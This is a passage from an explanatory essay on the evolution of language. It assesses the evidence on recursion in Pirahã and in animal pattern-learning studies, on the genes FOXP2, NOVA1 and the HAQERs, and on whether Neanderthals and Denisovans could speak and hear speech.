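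But their main hypothesis is about what people can learn. People whose language lacks embedding may still be able to learn it, just as people whose language has three vowels may be able to learn ten. To test this, researchers would need to study Pirahã people who had learned a language like Portuguese from early childhood. Everett doesn't claim that they would fail to learn embedding. He writes that human thought must be able to go beyond immediate experience, and that his claim is only about what Pirahã speakers express.

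It is even harder to tell from Pirahã sentences whether the operation that builds them is recursive. Everett gives an example meaning "She watched the tarantula closely". No sentence sits inside another here, but on Chomsky's theory Merge still applies to its own output, as it does in *bought the book*. Nevins and colleagues use "recursive" in this sense, while Everett's argument is about embedding, so Pirahã could lack embedding and still use Merge. However, the example doesn't prove that Pirahã uses Merge, because a simple template with slots for a subject, an object and a verb would produce the same words.

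This makes Pirahã much less of a threat to Chomsky's theory than it seemed in the debate. It also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any three-word sentence is then compatible with recursion. Pullum thinks the issue matters little for linguistics in general. It still matters for understanding the effects of language, because if Everett is right, a community can live, raise children and tell stories in a full human language without putting one sentence inside another. The first people capable of recursion could have done the same for a very long time.

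### Can animals learn nested patterns?

If some animals can handle recursion, it can't be what separates humans from all other species. Fitch and Hauser tested cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, on one syllable pattern from each of the two simplest levels of the hierarchy of formal languages. The first pattern alternated two kinds of syllables, as in ABAB. The second had a run of one kind followed by an equally long run of the other, as in AABB. The tamarins learned the first pattern but failed on the second in three experiments, while human adults quickly learned the second without instruction.

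Pinker and Jackendoff point out that the human listeners may not have used recursion. A woman spoke the A syllables and a man spoke the B syllables, so listeners only had to count, for example, three high syllables and then three low ones. In a nested dependency, the first A would belong with the last B, but the experiment did not require anyone to notice such pairs. The tamarins' failure might therefore reflect trouble with comparing quantities.

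Starlings did better in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds* (2006), in which Timothy Gentner and colleagues trained 11 of them on sequences of two kinds of starling sound, rattles and warbles. After thousands of trials, nine could tell the AABB pattern from the ABAB pattern, and they could also do so with longer sequences. But a bird could also pass by comparing the number of rattles with the number of warbles, so the same objection applies.

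In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (2020), Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues used a test that requires matching each opening bracket with its closing bracket. Participants learned to touch brackets on a screen in a nested order, then had to order combinations they had not practised. Counting alone cannot produce a nested order such as ( [ ] ), because ( [ ) ] has the same number of opening and closing brackets but crosses the pairs. Children aged three to five, adults in the United States and Tsimane' adults from Bolivia all tended to nest the new brackets. Three macaques also learned to do so, but only with additional exposure to the patterns.

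In *Recursive sequence generation by crows* (2022), Diana Liao and colleagues gave two carrion crows the same kind of test. The crows did about as well as the children and better than the macaques, and they kept producing nested orders when the researchers added a third pair.

Animals can pass this test in a simpler way too. In a nested sequence, the two halves of the innermost pair are always next to each other. An animal that has often touched ")" straight after "(" may keep doing so out of habit. If it starts with both opening brackets, this habit leads it to the matching closing bracket, and only one bracket is then left. Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot have argued that such associations can explain the crows' results. Longer sequences complicate this explanation but don't exclude it, since an animal can also learn associations between closing brackets.

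The children could have used the same shortcut, so this test alone does not justify crediting them with recursion and the crows with habit. We know children understand nested structure because they understand sentences. No crow has yet shown that it assigns different meanings to the inner and outer pairs.

### Combinations with meaning

Ape calls avoid this problem because they carry meaning, but they are short. In *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion* (2025), Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues described 16 two-call combinations in wild chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire. Some seem to add the two calls' meanings together or narrow them. Others occur in situations that neither call alone would lead a listener to expect.

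This system is richer than many researchers would have predicted, and it makes a complete break between ape calls and human words less plausible. But a chimpanzee could memorise 16 combinations one by one. Klinedinst makes the same objection to the claim that the four bonobo combinations follow a general rule. A two-call combination is also too short to contain another combination. The critical observation would be apes using a combination as a unit inside a longer one, with the meaning of the whole changing accordingly.

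### Is recursion all-or-none?

Even if the recursive rule is all-or-none, people's use of it comes in degrees. Most people can follow *the cat the dog chased escaped*, but far fewer can follow *the rat the cat the dog chased bit escaped*, which applies the same rule once more. Linguists can set such limits aside in a theory of grammar, but evolution could act only on what people managed to say, understand or think.

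Some kinds of recursion also need less memory than others. Pinker and Jackendoff distinguish embedding at the edge of a sentence from embedding in the middle. In *Ana doubts that Tom thinks that Emma left*, each clause begins where the previous one stops, so a speaker can produce the string by repeating a simple step. In *the cat the dog chased escaped*, the speaker has to interrupt one clause, finish another and return to the first. Ancestors with very little memory for unfinished phrases could have produced the first kind of sentence long before the second. Understanding the first kind still requires more than producing the string, because a listener must group the words correctly to know what Ana doubts.

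The best behavioural evidence for a sharp difference between humans and other animals comes from counting. Chimpanzees have learned to match the numerals up to nine with numbers of objects, but they needed thousands of trials, and each new numeral took as long as the one before. Children also learn the first three or four numbers slowly. Then, at about three and a half, they grasp that each number is one more than the last, and the rest follow. They seem to have acquired a rule that applies to its own output. But the children had already learned to recite the number words in order, while the chimpanzees learned each numeral separately. Hauser and colleagues mention that this difference in training might explain part of the gap, and that teaching animals an ordered list first would test this.

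Hauser and colleagues suggest that an animal might have recursion only for navigation, and that human ancestors later became able to apply it to words and numbers. If so, recursion itself would be old, and humans would differ in being able to use it more widely.

The evidence therefore supports an all-or-none rule only in the formal sense. How deeply people can nest phrases, how often they do it and what they apply it to are matters of degree, and each could have changed gradually even if the rule appeared in a single step. The case for unbounded recursion in humans still rests on Klinedinst's point that people can understand a sentence longer than any they have encountered, and animals have not yet matched that ability.

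## FOXP2, NOVA1 and the genetic evidence

Researchers can sometimes work out when a genetic change happened, which gives them evidence that living animals can't provide. If a single mutation gave *Homo sapiens* the core of syntax, everyone alive today should carry it and chimpanzees should not. DNA from Neanderthal and Denisovan remains could then show whether it arose before or after our ancestors separated from theirs. For a few years after 2002, the gene FOXP2 seemed to fit this account.

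### The KE family

In a London family known as the KE family, about half of the children in three generations had severe difficulty learning to speak. Fisher (2025), in *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities*, explains that this pattern suggested a fault in one copy of a single gene. Researchers traced the fault to part of chromosome 7. An unrelated boy with similar problems had a break in the same region of one copy of chromosome 7, and the break went through a previously unknown gene, now called FOXP2. In 2001, Fisher and others reported that all 15 affected members of the KE family had a mutation in that gene, while their unaffected relatives did not.

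The FOXP2 protein attaches to DNA and makes other genes more or less active. The KE mutation changes one of the protein's amino acids, and the altered protein attaches poorly. People with the mutation have trouble planning rapid sequences of mouth movements, a disorder called childhood apraxia of speech. Their errors are inconsistent and get worse in longer utterances. They also have trouble, to varying degrees, producing and understanding grammar, though some have a normal non-verbal IQ. In a survey of 28 people with FOXP2 mutations from 17 other families, 92% had speech disorders and 84% had language impairments.

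Some journalists called FOXP2 the "gene for language". Fisher objects that it is also active in the lungs, gut and heart, that fish and reptiles have versions of it, and that mice without a working copy die within weeks of birth. Most people with apraxia of speech don't have a FOXP2 mutation. In three studies of 34 to 70 patients each, researchers confidently identified a harmful mutation in 21% to 32% of cases, and these mutations affected many different genes.

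The KE family's disorder shows that speech needs FOXP2, but not that a change in FOXP2 created speech. Similarly, a broken wrist makes it hard to write, but wrists existed long before writing. The KE mutation affects a part of the protein that has stayed the same across many species, while the human protein differs from the chimpanzee's in another part, so the mutation did not return the family to an earlier stage of evolution. Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, stresses that the mutations known to cause the disorder are entirely distinct from the changes that occurred during human evolution.

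### The selective sweep that disappeared

In 2002, two teams reported that human FOXP2 differs from the chimpanzee version at two amino acids. This difference is notable because the protein changes very slowly. According to the review *FOXP2*, the human and mouse proteins differ at only three amino acids. One of the two human changes also arose separately in some carnivores and bats, so that change alone can't be enough for speech.

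The more exciting claim was that FOXP2 had undergone a selective sweep within the last 200,000 years, roughly when Berwick and Chomsky first placed the origin of Merge. In a sweep, a useful variant spreads so quickly that the surrounding DNA spreads with it, leaving people with nearly identical copies of the whole stretch. New mutations in that stretch are rare at first, so an excess of rare variants can be a sign of a past sweep.

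Geneticists often measure this excess with a statistic called Tajima's D:

D = (π − S/a₁) / √Var(π − S/a₁)

Here π is the average number of differences between two copies of the stretch, S is the number of sites that vary, and a₁ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) for n copies. In a population of constant size without selection, π and S/a₁ should be about equal, so D should be close to zero.

Suppose we compare ten copies and find ten sites that vary. Then a₁ is 2.83 and S/a₁ is about 3.5. If each variant appears in only one of the ten copies, two copies differ at 2 sites on average, and D is negative. If each variant appears in five of the ten, two copies differ at about 5.6 sites on average, and D is positive.

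In 2007, researchers found both amino acid changes in Neanderthals, which cast doubt on the claim of a recent sweep. Arnon and colleagues place the changes between 6 million and 600,000 years ago. A recent sweep could still have favored a different variant nearby, and one team proposed a variant outside the protein-coding part of FOXP2 that most living people have and Neanderthals lacked.

In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018), Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues revisited the original 2002 test, which had used only 20 people, most of them without recent African ancestry. They first analysed 53 genomes in similar proportions, about three-quarters non-African, and then analysed the African and non-African genomes separately.

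| Sample | D for FOXP2 | Average D for gene regions of the same length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 53 genomes | −1.31 | −0.76 |
| African genomes | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| Non-African genomes | −0.66 | −0.16 |

Only the value for the mixed sample falls in the lowest 5% for its group. The people who left Africa came from a small population, so their descendants are genetically similar and π is low. African populations are much more diverse. Adding a few African genomes to a mostly non-African sample introduces many variants that are rare in that sample. This raises S a great deal but hardly changes π, so D falls even without natural selection.

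Atkinson and colleagues found the same pattern for the whole gene in a second, larger dataset. In that dataset, the three short stretches examined in 2002 still gave an unusually low value for non-Africans, but not for Africans. A selective sweep in the ancestors of all living people should have lowered the value in both groups.

The evidence also counts against the proposed alternative target. Among seven ǂKhomani San people from South Africa, 43% of the gene copies had the older version of the variant. The San have the same capacity for language as everyone else, so language is very unlikely to have depended on the newer version.

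The two amino acid changes may still have been useful to some earlier ancestor. Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether selection had acted more than 200,000 years ago, but the result was inconclusive.

### Testing FOXP2 in mice and finches

Mice with the KE mutation have trouble learning motor skills and produce ultrasonic calls in altered sequences. When researchers reduced the activity of the zebra finch version of FOXP2 in Area X, a brain region crucial for learning songs, young males learned their songs less well. The gene therefore seems to help animals learn sequences of movements, including vocal ones, and human speech probably built on this older role.

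These experiments damaged the gene or reduced its activity, so they help show what it does but not what changed in humans. To study the human change, researchers gave mice the two human amino acids. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* describes the resulting changes in learning and in the shape and connections of nerve cells.

The effects on the animals' calls are less clear. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found minimal changes and another, conducted under more natural conditions, that found differences in call quality. We therefore have better evidence that the human changes affect the brain than that they affect the calls.

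### A newer change in NOVA1

The history of the gene NOVA1 is closer to what a sudden origin of language within our species would require. Its protein attaches to RNA, the working copies that cells make of genes, and influences how cells cut these copies and join selected pieces. This process, called splicing, lets one gene produce several proteins.

At position 197 of the NOVA1 protein, most mammals have the amino acid isoleucine, but modern humans have valine. Tajima and colleagues found isoleucine in the genomes of three Neanderthals and a Denisovan. In a database of 650,058 modern human sequences, all but six had valine. The New York Times (2025) dates the change to between 250,000 and 500,000 years ago, after the split from Neanderthals and Denisovans. The NOVA1 change is only one of 61 protein-altering genetic changes that set humans apart and are present in nearly everyone alive.

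Earlier researchers studied the change in brain organoids, which are small clusters of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. One group edited the cells to restore the older isoleucine version and found that the organoids differed in form and electrical activity. Another group made the same substitution in different stem cells and didn't find these effects. Tajima and colleagues think technical concerns still prevent a firm conclusion.

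Researchers gave mice the human version of NOVA1. The mice developed normally, and the human protein attached to RNA as strongly as the mouse version. But splicing changed in the RNA from 630 genes, including four of the 22 genes that a standard classification links to vocal behaviour, compared with about one expected by chance. In more than half of the 630 cases, the researchers didn't detect NOVA1 attached to the RNA, so some of the changes may be indirect.

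Mouse pups make ultrasonic calls when separated from their mothers, and adult males make them when courting females. Tajima and colleagues sorted the calls into four types according to how the pitch jumped:

- The edited pups made about as many calls as ordinary pups, but more of their calls with certain pitch jumps were in a higher frequency range.
- The edited males also called about as often as ordinary ones. Their longer calls without jumps were lower in pitch, and their highest calls with jumps varied more in pitch.

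It isn't clear that other mice notice the altered calls. When the researchers played recordings of edited and ordinary pups from opposite ends of a box, mothers showed no preference for either. The researchers did not test how females respond to the edited males' courtship calls.

Squeaks that vary more in pitch are still very far from syntax, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the edited mice combined units of meaning. Mice also have very little ability to learn new calls. The vocal changes may not be specific to NOVA1. Mice with the human version of FOXP2 showed some similar ones, which Tajima and colleagues suggest could reflect effects on the same brain circuits. But perhaps many changes to genes active in the brain would alter a mouse's squeaks. Researchers could test this by putting some of the other 60 genetic changes into mice and recording their squeaks.

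Robert Darnell, whose laboratory led the study, says in Rockefeller University's *A single protein may have helped shape the emergence of spoken language* that NOVA1 may be "a bona fide human 'language gene'", although only one of many human-specific changes. But his co-author Erich Jarvis told The New York Times that he wouldn't call it "the" language gene. Jarvis thinks the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals could already talk, and that NOVA1 was one of the last steps, perhaps widening the range of sounds. An effect on sounds is more plausible than a role in syntax, but the altered squeaks are weak evidence for either.

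The evidence that natural selection favoured the change is also modest. One test for ancient sweeps gave a p-value of 0.046, which Tajima and colleagues call only suggestive because they ran several tests. Another estimated the selection coefficient at 0.00082, an advantage of roughly 0.08%. In a population of about 12,000, even an advantage this small can outweigh chance over many generations. But it is over 100 times smaller than the 10% that Berwick and Chomsky treat as an upper limit for selection in humans. If the estimate is even roughly right, the mutation did not transform the lives of the people who first had it.

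### Why some people have better language skills

Researchers can also look for genes that affect language by studying ordinary differences between people. In a genome-wide association study, they test millions of places in the genome where people commonly differ, to see whether one version goes with higher scores on some measure. With a million tests, the usual threshold of 1 in 20 would produce about 50,000 false positives, so they use a threshold of about 1 in 20 million. Each variant usually has a tiny effect, so they need very large samples. Fisher reports that researchers studying 5.4 million people found over 12,000 sites that together explain up to 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry.

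Research on language is far behind, partly because big medical databases rarely include language tests. In *Genome-wide analyses of individual differences in quantitatively assessed reading- and language-related skills*, Eising, Mirza-Schreiber and colleagues (2022) combined data from 22 groups, with up to 33,959 people for a single skill. They studied how well people read, spell, repeat made-up words and manipulate the sounds within words. Only one place in the genome passed their threshold for statistical significance, and only for reading words.

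Together, common genetic variants explained between 13% of the variation (for repeating made-up words) and 26% (for reading them). Twin studies give much higher estimates of the genetic contribution, from 34% for a group of language measures to 80% for spelling. *Shared genetics between ADHD and reading/language abilities* describes much of this contribution as still unresolved.

Earlier, smaller studies had proposed about 20 genes for reading and language, but Eising and colleagues found support for only one. Common variants of FOXP2 don't seem to matter much either. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* reports no link between language ability and any of 13 such variants in 812 people.

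Studies with larger samples have found more genetic associations. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* combines two earlier datasets into an effective sample of about 1.2 million people and links 80 regions of the genome to dyslexia. Writing is too recent for these variants to have evolved for reading, though reading draws on the abilities behind spoken language.

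An association study can only detect variants that some people have and others don't. If everyone has the mutation that made Merge possible, it explains none of the differences in their test scores. So the finding that many variants each have a small effect on language skills today doesn't show that language evolved in many small steps.

### Regions that changed before the Neanderthal split

In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) tried to connect differences in language ability among people today with evolutionary history. They used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. They took the effect sizes from a large study of general cognitive performance, then calculated separate scores for parts of the genome that changed at different times.

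The strongest result came from human ancestor quickly evolved regions (HAQERs), which changed rapidly after our lineage split from the chimpanzees' but before it split from the Neanderthals'. They make up less than 0.1% of the genome, and most affect when and where genes are active rather than coding for proteins.

Casten and colleagues studied 350 children who had taken 17 language and cognitive tests between kindergarten and fourth grade. About 300,000 variants from outside the HAQERs explained 3.7% of the differences in how well the children repeated spoken sentences. Adding 1,763 variants from HAQERs raised this to 7.7%. The HAQER score had no clear link with non-verbal IQ.

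Casten and colleagues then found links with verbal measures in other datasets totaling over 100,000 people, but the effects were much smaller. In the UK Biobank, a British health database, a HAQER score predicted memory for spoken numbers in 84,433 people (p = 0.002). In a sample that large, this p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01, which explains about 0.01% of the differences between people. Casten and colleagues attribute the weaker results to briefer language tests, and for the Biobank they also had to use a different score, based on word reading. Both differences could matter, but first estimates from small samples are often too high, so the 4% gain among the 350 children is probably a large overestimate.

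A separate analysis used rare variants instead of these scores. In a study of autism, people with more of the rare variants that restore the ancestral version of DNA in or near HAQERs were more likely to have a developmental language disorder, but no more likely to have an intellectual disability. This makes it more plausible that HAQERs affect language today.

The reason these regions evolved is less clear. The biologist Mark Pagel, who was not involved in the research, points out in Scientific American's *How did humans evolve language* that they changed while our ancestors' brains were growing rapidly, and may have evolved for brain growth. This suggestion fits Casten and colleagues' own finding that HAQERs tend to lie near variants linked to head size at birth. Bigger brains could have evolved first and only later been used for language.

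Casten and colleagues also calculated scores for ten Neanderthals and Denisovans. Their average HAQER score was higher than that of modern people, but their score for the rest of the genome was about three standard deviations lower. Scores based on one population often work badly in another, as Casten and colleagues warn, so neither number is good evidence of how well Neanderthals could talk.

Some evidence points to a later period. People outside Africa have inherited some DNA from Neanderthals, but long stretches of their genomes contain hardly any Neanderthal DNA. Eising and colleagues found that these stretches contribute more than expected to differences in reading and language skills. FOXP2 lies in one of the largest stretches, though Fisher cautions that nobody yet understands what this means biologically.

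### Is a single mutation still possible?

Neither of the two changes in the FOXP2 protein can be a mutation that gave language to *Homo sapiens* alone, because Neanderthals had them too. This rules out the best-known candidate. The remaining candidates include the 61 protein changes, which are an obvious place to look, and changes that affect only when and where genes are active. Finding the right one would be difficult because nobody knows how the brain carries out Merge or, therefore, what a mutation for it would do.

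Living people with the older version of a gene could provide a more direct test. Darnell is looking for carriers of the older NOVA1 to test their speech. If someone with two older copies spoke and understood complex sentences normally, we would know that language doesn't require the newer version. A carrier with only one older copy would be less informative, because the one newer copy might be enough for normal language.

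Such tests also matter for dating language, because language as we know it can't be older than any variant it requires. Nobody has shown that it requires the human-specific changes in FOXP2, NOVA1 or the HAQERs, so their ages don't yet set an earliest date for language. They don't set a latest date either, since a variant could have existed long before the other things language needs were in place.

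## Whether Neanderthals and Denisovans had language

Evidence about our extinct relatives might date language where genetic evidence can't. Arnon and colleagues put the last common ancestor of modern humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans at about 600,000 years ago. If that ancestor had language, a later mutation in *Homo sapiens* can't have created it, and even the earlier date Berwick and Chomsky now prefer for Merge would be too late.

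If Neanderthals had language, the simplest explanation would be that they inherited it from the ancestor they shared with *Homo sapiens*. But they could also have evolved it separately, or acquired a crucial gene variant by interbreeding with early *Homo sapiens*. Proof that they lacked language would be even less conclusive. It would not show that language arose suddenly in our own lineage, because the roughly 24,000 generations since the split are plenty of time for a gradual origin.

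### The case for an ancient shared language

Dediu and Levinson define language as the whole set of abilities that connect sound with meaning. They think Neanderthals had modern speech, words built from individually meaningless sounds, some systematic way of combining words, and conventions for using them. They think all this evolved in the million years or so between *Homo erectus* and the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans.

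Much of the evidence for Neanderthal language comes from how Neanderthals lived. Making one of their more complex stone tools took a sequence of about fifty actions, which modern students need months to learn. Neanderthals also attached tools to handles with pitch that they extracted using fire, hunted mammoths and survived in a sub-Arctic climate. Their children seem to have grown up about as slowly as ours, which would have given them time to learn a language.

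Dediu and Levinson say that none of this would have been possible without recognisably modern language. That is too strong, because people can learn toolmaking by imitation, and a protolanguage might have been enough to organise a hunt. They are more convincing when they argue that simple technology doesn't show a lack of language. Indigenous Tasmanians had no bone tools or tools with handles, but nobody doubts that they had language. The Neanderthal population in Europe was also perhaps a tenth the size of the modern human population that succeeded it, and small populations find it harder to maintain complex skills.

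In *Neanderthal language revisited*, Dediu and Levinson (2018) accepted that new genetic data pointed to some cognitive differences between Neanderthals and modern humans, as they would expect after hundreds of thousands of years of partly separate evolution. They still described Neanderthals as fully articulate.

Their argument against a sudden origin has a gap. They say their proposals are neutral about any special faculty for syntax, yet they conclude that a single mutation can no longer explain language. Someone who believes that one mutation produced Merge, and only Merge, could accept that Neanderthals had speech, thousands of words and a rule of mentioning the agent first, without giving up that view.

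### The reply

In *Neanderthal language?*, Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall (2013) object that Dediu and Levinson never describe language in enough detail to test their claims. Berwick and colleagues describe it as three internal systems, for syntax, meaning and sound structure, with one link to speech or sign and another to thought. They want evidence for all of these components, most of which leave no fossils.

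Berwick and colleagues also accuse Dediu and Levinson of citing genetic evidence selectively. Neanderthals shared modern humans' changes to the FOXP2 protein, but Berwick and colleagues point out that they lacked the modern versions of several other genes that may be relevant to language. Dediu and Levinson had listed some of these differences and expected their effects to be small. Nobody knows enough about what the genes do to say who is right.

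Berwick and colleagues are right that a Neanderthal with a modern throat need not have had modern syntax. But they hold the two sides to different standards. They doubt there could be any evidence for Dediu and Levinson's claims and recommend not speculating, yet they also say that archaeology supports a recent origin for language. If we can't infer from bones and tools that Neanderthals had syntax, we can't infer that they lacked it either. The same goes for the earliest *Homo sapiens*, as Berwick and colleagues acknowledge.

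### Could Neanderthals speak?

The hyoid is a small U-shaped bone in the throat that helps anchor the tongue. A Neanderthal hyoid from Kebara in Israel, about 60,000 years old, has an essentially modern shape. So do hyoids from El Sidrón and the much older site of Sima de los Huesos, both in Spain. The hyoid of *Australopithecus afarensis* and one that researchers attribute to *Homo erectus* look more archaic.

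Many primates have air sacs, pouches connected to the vocal tract. Modelling by Bart de Boer suggests that these make speech sounds harder to tell apart. Dediu and Levinson infer that our lineage had lost them by the time of our common ancestor with Neanderthals and Denisovans. But Ekström, Gärdenfors and colleagues (2025), in *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, note that chimpanzees, which have air sacs, produce calls resembling the vowels in *ma* and *boot*, so air sacs may not be much of an obstacle to speech.

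The shape of the hyoid also doesn't show how low the bone sat in the throat. In adult humans, the mouth and throat form two sections of roughly equal length, and the tongue can narrow one while widening the other. This helps us produce the vowels in *ma*, *see* and *boot*, which remain recognisable even when the tongue is slightly out of place. Babies have a higher larynx and a shorter throat, and can't make the full range of adult vowels.

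In 1971, Philip Lieberman and Edmund Crelin reconstructed the vocal tract of a Neanderthal from La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France. They estimated the position of the larynx from the base of the skull and placed it high, as in a baby. They used a computer to simulate every shape the tract could take. *Evolution of the human tongue and emergence of speech biomechanics* reports that the simulated Neanderthal had a wider range of vowels than chimpanzees use, but could not produce [a], [i] or [u].

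Later researchers showed that the skull features Lieberman and Crelin used can't reliably locate the hyoid, and a lower position now seems more likely. Many mammals also lower the larynx when they call, so its resting position is a poor guide to the sounds they can make. Louis-Jean Boë and colleagues ran a different simulation and found that even a Neanderthal with a high hyoid would have had about our range of vowels. De Boer and Tecumseh Fitch objected that this reasoning was circular, because Boë's model was based on modern human vocal tracts.

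The dispute over vowels matters less for language than its length suggests. Most English speakers could work out that *Emme sew the perete* means "Emma saw the pirate", especially if they already knew about both. *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* likewise argues that people could communicate by speech with a nonhuman vocal tract, though with somewhat more errors.

Breathing may be a better clue than vowels. Speakers breathe in quickly and let the air out slowly, which takes fine control of the chest muscles. The nerves for these muscles run through a canal in the spine that is wider in modern humans and Neanderthals than in a well-preserved *Homo erectus* skeleton from Nariokotome in Kenya. Dediu and Levinson see no likely reason for the extra nerves except speech. But singing needs similar control, and Ekström and colleagues list captive gorillas that control their breath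 well enough to play wind instruments.

*Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* also draws a conclusion about the brain from the anatomy of the throat. A low larynx makes choking more likely, so evolution would not have favoured it unless our ancestors already had the brain circuits to talk. The argument is clever, but speech may not have been what first lowered the larynx. Ekström and colleagues explain that as the face shrank back beneath the brain, the tongue had less room, which eventually forced the larynx down. They connect the smaller jaw with tools and softer food.

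### Could Neanderthals hear speech?

In 2021, a team led by Mercedes Conde-Valverde used CT scans to build 3D models of the ears of five Neanderthals. They calculated how much sound of each frequency would reach the inner ear, then worked out the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the ear transmits well. A wide bandwidth helps listeners tell consonants apart, because sounds like *s* and *f* are much higher in frequency than vowels.

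The Neanderthals' hearing bandwidth was similar to that of living humans and wider than that of the earlier people from Sima de los Huesos, mainly because their ears transmitted more sound between 4 and 5 kHz. Binghamton University quotes Conde-Valverde as saying that Neanderthal communication was "as complex and efficient as modern human speech". The study can't show this, because an ear that transmits consonants well is useful for speech but isn't evidence of what anyone said.

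Stoessel, David and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory thresholds compatible with optimal speech reception likely evolved before the human-chimpanzee split*, raise a more serious problem. Researchers had long believed that humans hear speech frequencies better than chimpanzees do, but the only two studies of chimpanzee hearing disagreed about this. Stoessel and colleagues took ears from the bodies of 11 humans, four chimpanzees and three bonobos, played sounds into them and used a laser to measure how the smallest ear bone moved. They added the effect of the outer ear canal from a computer model. The differences were statistically clear at these frequencies:

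| Frequency | Ears that transmitted more sound | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2–1.1 kHz | Chimpanzees and bonobos | 8.8 decibels |
| 2.6–3.1 kHz | Chimpanzees and bonobos | 9.3 decibels |
| 4.2 kHz | Humans | 8.1 decibels |

Earlier models had underestimated chimpanzees' hearing, probably because they combined chimpanzee bones with human values for soft tissue such as the eardrum. Humans do hear better than chimpanzees around 4 kHz, where Neanderthals' hearing had also improved, but this advantage may not matter for language. Children whose hearing is up to 13 decibels worse than normal still learn to speak and understand speech without significant difficulty. Stoessel and colleagues conclude that our ancestors' hearing was good enough for speech before they split from chimpanzees, and that the growth of the brain gave the human ear its unusual shape.

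Conde-Valverde's result is also some evidence against the idea that we and Neanderthals inherited language from a common ancestor. The people of Sima de los Huesos were early relatives of the Neanderthals who lived after that lineage had split from ours. If their hearing had a narrower bandwidth than that of later Neanderthals, the wider bandwidth probably evolved in Neanderthals independently of us. If wide bandwidth is a sign of modern speech, then at least part of modern speech probably evolved twice.

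### Methylation and the voice

The shape of the face and throat depends partly on how active certain genes are, which DNA sequences alone don't show. Cells regulate genes partly by methylation, which attaches small chemical tags to the DNA, often to the letter C. Genes that are heavily tagged near their start are usually less active.

Researchers can't read methyl tags directly in ancient DNA, but the tags affect how DNA decays. Over thousands of years, an untagged C tends to turn into uracil, which doesn't belong in DNA and which laboratories can remove. A tagged C turns into T, an ordinary DNA letter. If many fragments from an ancient bone have a T where others have a C, that C probably carried a tag. Researchers can repeat this along the genome to build a methylation map.

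In 2020, David Gokhman and colleagues compared DNA methylation maps from Neanderthals, a Denisovan and modern humans. According to Arnon and colleagues' summary of this work, several of the changes found only in modern humans involve genes that affect the face and voice. This suggests that part of our vocal anatomy evolved after our lineage split from theirs, so Neanderthals may have sounded different from us.

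The evidence is indirect, since a methylation map from bone doesn't show how active a gene was in the larynx, let alone in the brain. Even if the voice did change, that wouldn't show that grammar changed too.

### Words with a narrower language

The anatomical evidence makes it likely that Neanderthals could produce and hear many distinct speech sounds. But it reveals almost nothing about whether they had syntax, since even a parrot can pronounce *Emma saw the pirate* without knowing who saw whom.

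Many researchers now think Neanderthals and Denisovans had something between no language and full modern language. Steven Mithen, who earlier favoured a holistic protolanguage, argued in 2024 that Neanderthals had words but a narrower language than ours. Dediu and Levinson are closer to this view than their critics suggest, since they allow that modern humans may have had more speech sounds, larger vocabularies or more complex syntax. *A Gradualist Scenario for Language Evolution* emphasises this concession.

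In *Pleistocene origins of cultural and linguistic diversification*, Cerrito, van Schaik and colleagues propose a more specific difference. Human groups constantly change how they speak, partly to mark who belongs, but their languages tend to return to the same limited set of patterns. For example, English speakers once negated sentences with *ne*, then strengthened it to *na-wiht*, shortened that to *not*, and now often say *n't*. Because languages draw on the same patterns, a child from anywhere can learn any of them.

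Cerrito and colleagues think that Neanderthals shared the basic capacity for language but not this kind of change. Neanderthals lived in small, isolated groups, one of which may have had no genetic contact with its neighbours for about 50,000 years, and left few ornaments that could have marked group identity. The genetic basis of their capacity for language could therefore have kept changing until they could no longer learn human languages well.

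Isolation could have let the groups diverge, but it is less clear why marking group identity would have stopped genetic change in our own species, since people can invent new accents while their brains continue to evolve. The proposal also depends on what Neanderthals did not leave behind, which is weak evidence about how they spoke.

### What interbreeding shows

Dediu and Levinson think Neanderthals most likely contributed about 2.5% of the DNA of people outside Africa. They date the interbreeding to between 65,000 and 47,000 years ago, and suggest that the groups probably shouldn't be considered separate species. Berwick and colleagues reply that closely related species often exchange a few genes. Interbreeding also doesn't require language, so it doesn't show that Neanderthals had it.

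Some children of these unions survived and had children of their own, which is more informative than the unions themselves but still weak evidence of what Neanderthals could do with their own genes alone. A child with one parent from each group had a modern copy of nearly every gene, and one copy may have been enough for language. The child might therefore have managed in a community of modern humans even if Neanderthal genes alone made language impossible. Later descendants usually had at least one modern copy too. If 2.5% of the copies of some gene came from Neanderthals, only about one person in 1,600 would have had two Neanderthal copies.

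The long stretches of our genome with hardly any Neanderthal DNA could be evidence that Neanderthals differed from us in their capacity for language. Cerrito and colleagues report that these stretches are unusually rich in genes active in the developing cortex and in two deeper brain areas, the striatum and the cerebellum, that help make speech fluent. Natural selection may have removed the Neanderthal versions of these genes because they interfered with language. But the same brain areas also control movement and habits, so selection may have removed them for other reasons.

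### The Denisovans

Researchers discovered the Denisovans through DNA, and still know far less about their bodies and tools than about Neanderthals'. Denisovans shared our FOXP2 protein but lacked our version of NOVA1. They contributed about 4% of the DNA of Papuans, Melanesians and Aboriginal Australians. The best reason to think they had language is that they were a sister group of the Neanderthals, so they would have inherited whatever capacity for language their common ancestor had.

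The linguist David Gil has suggested that the relatively simple grammar of some languages between mainland South-East Asia and western New Guinea is a trace of contact with Denisovans. This is very speculative. Adults who learn each other's languages can simplify a grammar without any Denisovan influence, and the trace would have had to last for tens of thousands of years.

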